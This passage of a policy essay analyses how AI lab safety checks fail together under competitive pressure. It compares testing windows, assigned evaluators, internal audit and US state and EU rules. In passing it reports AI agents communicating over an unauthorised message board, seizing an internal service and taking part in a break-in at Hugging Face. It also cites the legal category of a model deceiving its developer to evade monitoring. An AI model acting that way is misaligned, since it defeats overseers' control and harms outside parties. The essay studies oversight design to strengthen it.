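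## Ways to make the checks less dependent on one another

Adding another check is an obvious response to an episode like the Hugging Face incident, and it helps more if the new check doesn't tend to fail when the others do. In the earlier example of calm and pressured releases, 2.5% of dangerous models got past all three layers. A fourth layer of the same kind, which misses 5% of dangers in calm periods and 50% under pressure, would cut that to 1.25%. One that misses 14% in both periods would cut it to 0.35%.

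These two candidates for the fourth layer have the same average miss rate, but the steady one is the better addition, which a lab comparing only averages would not see. When the other three layers have all missed a danger, the release is almost certainly a pressured one. In pressured releases, the steady layer catches 86% of dangers and the other candidate catches half. The steady layer would still be the better addition if it missed 49% of dangers in all releases.

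The most useful reforms protect existing checks from a shared cause of failure, or add one that the cause doesn't affect. Proposals exist for addressing four such causes: lack of time, dependence on the lab's money, the lab's control of information, and checkers' career ties to the lab.

### A testing window that a rival can't shorten

Under a minimum testing window, a lab couldn't release a model until its testers had worked on it for a set time, such as four weeks. Executives could no longer respond to a rival's launch by cutting the tests short. In the example of calm and pressured releases, a window that halved each layer's miss rate under pressure would reduce the joint failure rate to 0.3%, about as much as adding the steady fourth layer. With both reforms, about one dangerous model in 2,200 would get past every check.

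None of the three US state laws on frontier AI sets such a window. A related 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required extensive testing before launch. The governor vetoed it over fears that it would make the state's AI industry less competitive, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. SB 53, which California passed the following year, leaves developers to choose their own tests and explain them. Anthropic has promised to wait a fixed 14 days before using a new frontier model in its research, but the promise is voluntary and doesn't apply to releases.

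Even if a law set the same testing window for every lab it covered, labs outside its reach would gain an advantage, and the public would wait longer for useful models. The law would also need to define carefully when the window starts and restarts. If it started when testers received any version of the model, a lab could hand over an early checkpoint and finish training during the window. If every change restarted it, a lab might put off fixing a flaw that its testers had found.

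### Evaluators whom the lab doesn't choose

AI evaluation could use a scheme like the one that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest. Each lab might pay in proportion to its revenue. A regulator or nonprofit would then assign an evaluator to each model, pay the evaluator a fixed fee and ask another team to repeat a sample of the tests.

With new legislation, a state could collect evaluators' fees from large developers and choose the evaluators itself. No frontier lab's evaluators are known to be paid and chosen this way. However, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both make large developers share the state's cost of administering the law, and a state could collect evaluators' fees in the same way.

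Assigning evaluators from a shared pool also has drawbacks. An evaluator might spend much of a short testing window learning how an unfamiliar lab works, and regular reassignment would spread each lab's secrets among more people. The organization running the pool would also become a new common cause of failure, because if it misjudged what makes an evaluator competent, it would send weak evaluators to every lab.

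### Who chooses the auditor under the new laws

The three state laws share a template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Their main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act.

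| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Published July 2025 |
| Outside check | None required; developers describe how they use third parties | None required; developers describe how they use third parties | Yearly audit of compliance | External evaluation of models, with two exemptions |
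| Who chooses the outsider | The developer, if it wants one | The developer, if it wants one | The developer | The developer |
| Conditions on the outsider | None | None | Competence; no financial interest in either direction; fee can't depend on the result | Independence and suitable qualifications |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; five for a serious cybersecurity breach |

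Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026). The company hires and pays its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat originally did. It can't make the fee depend on the findings, but it can hire a different auditor the following year, so an auditor who wants to keep the client still has a reason to be lenient.

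SB 315 also bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so it presumably couldn't hire Goodfire for this audit while it kept the stake. The wording is less clear about a shared investor, such as Sequoia, which owns part of both OpenAI and the security company Irregular.

The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety, but it doesn't need a licence. A large accounting firm could probably qualify by hiring some specialists. It would have less to lose from offending a lab than METR or Apollo Research would, but it might be worse at noticing a missing experiment.

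The audit mainly covers whether the company met the law's requirements, including that it follow its own safety framework, so a lab with a weak framework could pass. But the auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough power. That would give outsiders a rare view of a lab's governance.

A company that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original version of New York's law allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. California's lawmakers similarly cut their maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.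 Labs may worry more about bad publicity than about any of these fines.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to checking each model, because it requires companies that sign it to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, a company can skip the external evaluation if it shows that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

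Both exemptions could let checks fail together. If evaluators missed a danger in the earlier model, the company could use their mistaken result to exempt the new model from evaluation, which would be a cascade. Qualified evaluators are hardest to find when several labs are about to launch, so the exemption for a lack of evaluators may apply most often to releases whose internal testers are also short of time.

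The European Commission has stronger powers to enforce the AI Act than the states have to enforce their laws. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to models and order recalls, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Getting information past the executives

SB 315 is meant to give directors a source of information besides the executives. Large developers must let safety staff report dangers anonymously and must give whoever made the report monthly updates on the company's response. They must also share these reports and their responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report.

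Quarterly updates can reach a board too late. OpenAI staff noticed agents using an unauthorised message board in late May 2026, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. If one of them had filed an anonymous report then, at a company that updated its directors every 13 weeks, the directors would have had a 46% chance of seeing it before the break-in. This assumes the report was equally likely to arrive at any point in the cycle. A company could instead send serious reports to the board immediately. It could also let outside evaluators contact the board, as Transluce's agreement with OpenAI does. SB 315 doesn't require its auditors to report to the directors.

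Mandatory incident reports go to the state, so they can bypass executives and directors. OpenAI's responders discovered on about 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal service. If the company had treated this as a reportable incident straight away, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the break-in began. The 15-day deadline in California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

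But OpenAI might not have had to report it. The three states define a critical safety incident almost identically, and most of the definition requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents' behaviour may have met that description, but OpenAI says it didn't yet understand what their unauthorised communication meant. A company that misjudges an incident may therefore not report it, leaving the state unaware of it as well.

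Developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally, normally every three months. This covers models that never reach a release check, such as the main model in the Hugging Face attack, but the state still depends on the quality of the company's own assessment.

A right to publish would let evaluators warn everyone else. SB 315 instead requires the company to publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The company can remove trade secrets and anything that might endanger security or public safety, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It only has to send the state the redacted version, so regulators may be unable to tell whether a cut was justified. They could check more easily if the auditor gave them the full report, but that would create another copy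 of the secrets that could be stolen.

### Protecting the people who do the checking

The California law protects staff who report catastrophic dangers, or violations of the law, to regulators or their employer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Lawmakers removed protection for contractors before passing the law. SB 315 protects disclosures to state and federal authorities, to managers and to colleagues with the power to investigate.

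Outside evaluators aren't on the Illinois list. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. An Illinois employee in a similar situation might get little help from this part of the law. Adding every evaluator to the list could expose trade secrets, but a narrower rule might protect employees who answer questions from an evaluator the company invited in.

Evaluators who hope for a job at the lab they evaluate could be subject to a cooling-off period of a year or two before they can work there. SB 315 requires auditors to disclose conflicts of interest but sets no such period. However, capable people may refuse to become evaluators if doing so closes off the best-paid jobs in their field. Their employer or a pooled fund could pay them during the waiting period, which would make the rule easier to accept but more expensive.

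Schuett suggests that internal auditors, who would report to the board, ask how the safety team chooses its tests and find out through an industry body what other developers test for. This could expose a blind spot that the safety team shares with everyone who reads its reports. The auditors could also sit in on discussions of the results, in case people who want to release the model play down a bad score.

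A worried engineer could also go to them without revealing secrets to an outsider, because they work inside the company. That might have helped at OpenAI, where the dispute over the three dismissals was partly about what staff had shared and with whom.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit has drawbacks. It slows labs down, and he thinks it might have delayed GPT-4 by further weeks or months. Management often finds informal ways to influence its auditors. Few people understand both auditing and AI, so labs would have to train auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. Schuett also says it is hard to tell whether internal audit would have made a difference in OpenAI's board crisis.

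Gomez and colleagues examine how a lab might set up an internal audit function. The lab's own employees would know the company well and could see sensitive material without taking it outside, but the public might doubt that a lab can audit itself impartially. An outside firm would look more independent and could start sooner, but it would see less and might want to sell the lab other services. They favour an in-house head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists when necessary. Auditors who come from the lab's technical teams would need a cooling-off period so that they don't audit controls they helped design.

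Internal audit is better suited to finding out, between launches, why the other layers do worse under pressure, and telling the directors, than to adding one more test before each launch. Companies usually audit their riskiest areas once a year, while labs release a major model about every 110 days, so there would be about three releases for every audit. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, longer than the four weeks METR had with GPT-5. A rival's launch doesn't change the date of a yearly audit, though Schuett warns that managers may still press auditors to hurry.

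### Distance and access

Many of these proposals would move checkers further from the lab, while the pilots that embed evaluators move them closer. Embedded evaluators see more than distant ones but have more reason to please the lab, and they may come to share the staff's views or fear losing their access.

The calm and pressured releases can show what is at stake. Suppose a lab with the original three layers chooses one of these evaluators as its fourth layer. The miss rates are invented:

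| Fourth layer | Misses in calm periods | Misses under pressure | Misses on average | All four layers miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant evaluator | 40% | 40% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Embedded evaluator who stays firm | 5% | 20% | 8% | 0.5% |
| Embedded evaluator who gives way | 5% | 60% | 16% | 1.5% |

The embedded evaluator that gives way misses far fewer dangers overall than the distant one, but the rate of joint failure is 50% higher with it. The extra dangers it catches are mostly in calm periods, when the other layers would probably have caught them anyway. If the embedded evaluator stays firm, its access is clearly worth having. A lab can't be sure in advance which kind it will get, so it has good reason to use both an embedded and a distant evaluator. Even if the embedded one gives way, using both would reduce joint failure to 0.6%, provided the distant one didn't rely on the embedded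 one's report.

Labs can also give evaluators more access without embedding them in the company. Gomez and colleagues recommend matching the access to the question the auditor is asking. An auditor who wants to know whether the board receives bad news needs minutes and organisation charts, which are fairly safe to share. To find out whether staff follow a procedure, the auditor also needs interviews and incident records, because written policies describe only what is supposed to happen. Checking a model's behaviour directly requires the most sensitive material, such as logs or the model's weights.

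A lab can let auditors examine that material in a clean room, a controlled environment from which they can't remove data, or it can limit how long they have access. OpenAI gave Apollo Research time-limited access to the chain of thought of o3 and o4-mini. SB 315 lets companies restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to work on site. These restrictions protect secrets but make it harder for another team to check the work by repeating it.

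### Would a government auditor escape the race?

A rival's launch doesn't threaten a government auditor's income, but governments compete too. Gomez and colleagues write that the rivalry between the United States and China has made AI leadership a matter of national security. They cite evidence that both governments expect to manage risks later instead of restricting development in advance. The veto of California's SB 1047 shows that state officials can also worry about competitiveness. According to IAPP's report on the New York law, the White House has issued an executive order to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding.

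National competition creates pressure for years, while a product launch does so for weeks. The longer pressure is more likely to leave a government auditor with weak rules for every release than to make it rush one particular test. In the arithmetic, such an auditor might resemble the distant evaluator, which misses 40% of dangers in both calm and pressured releases. Despite this mediocre record, adding the auditor as a fourth layer would prevent more joint failures than adding another check that runs on the lab's timetable. The advantage would shrink if the government wanted a particular model quickly, for example for its armed forces.

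Several governments are also less likely to all back down than one government is. The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), less than two years after California's governor vetoed mandatory testing. New York gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The EU has its own regulator and deadlines for reporting incidents (BCLP, *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

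A federal law could make the American checks depend on one another again. All three states let companies meet some state requirements by following a federal law that the state has designated as adequate. This saves companies from reporting the same incident several times, but if the federal rules left out a kind of incident, every state that relied on them could miss it too. In New York and California, this applies only to incident reports. Illinois would let companies meet more of its requirements this way, but only if the federal law also required independent audits at least roughly as strict as those in SB 315.
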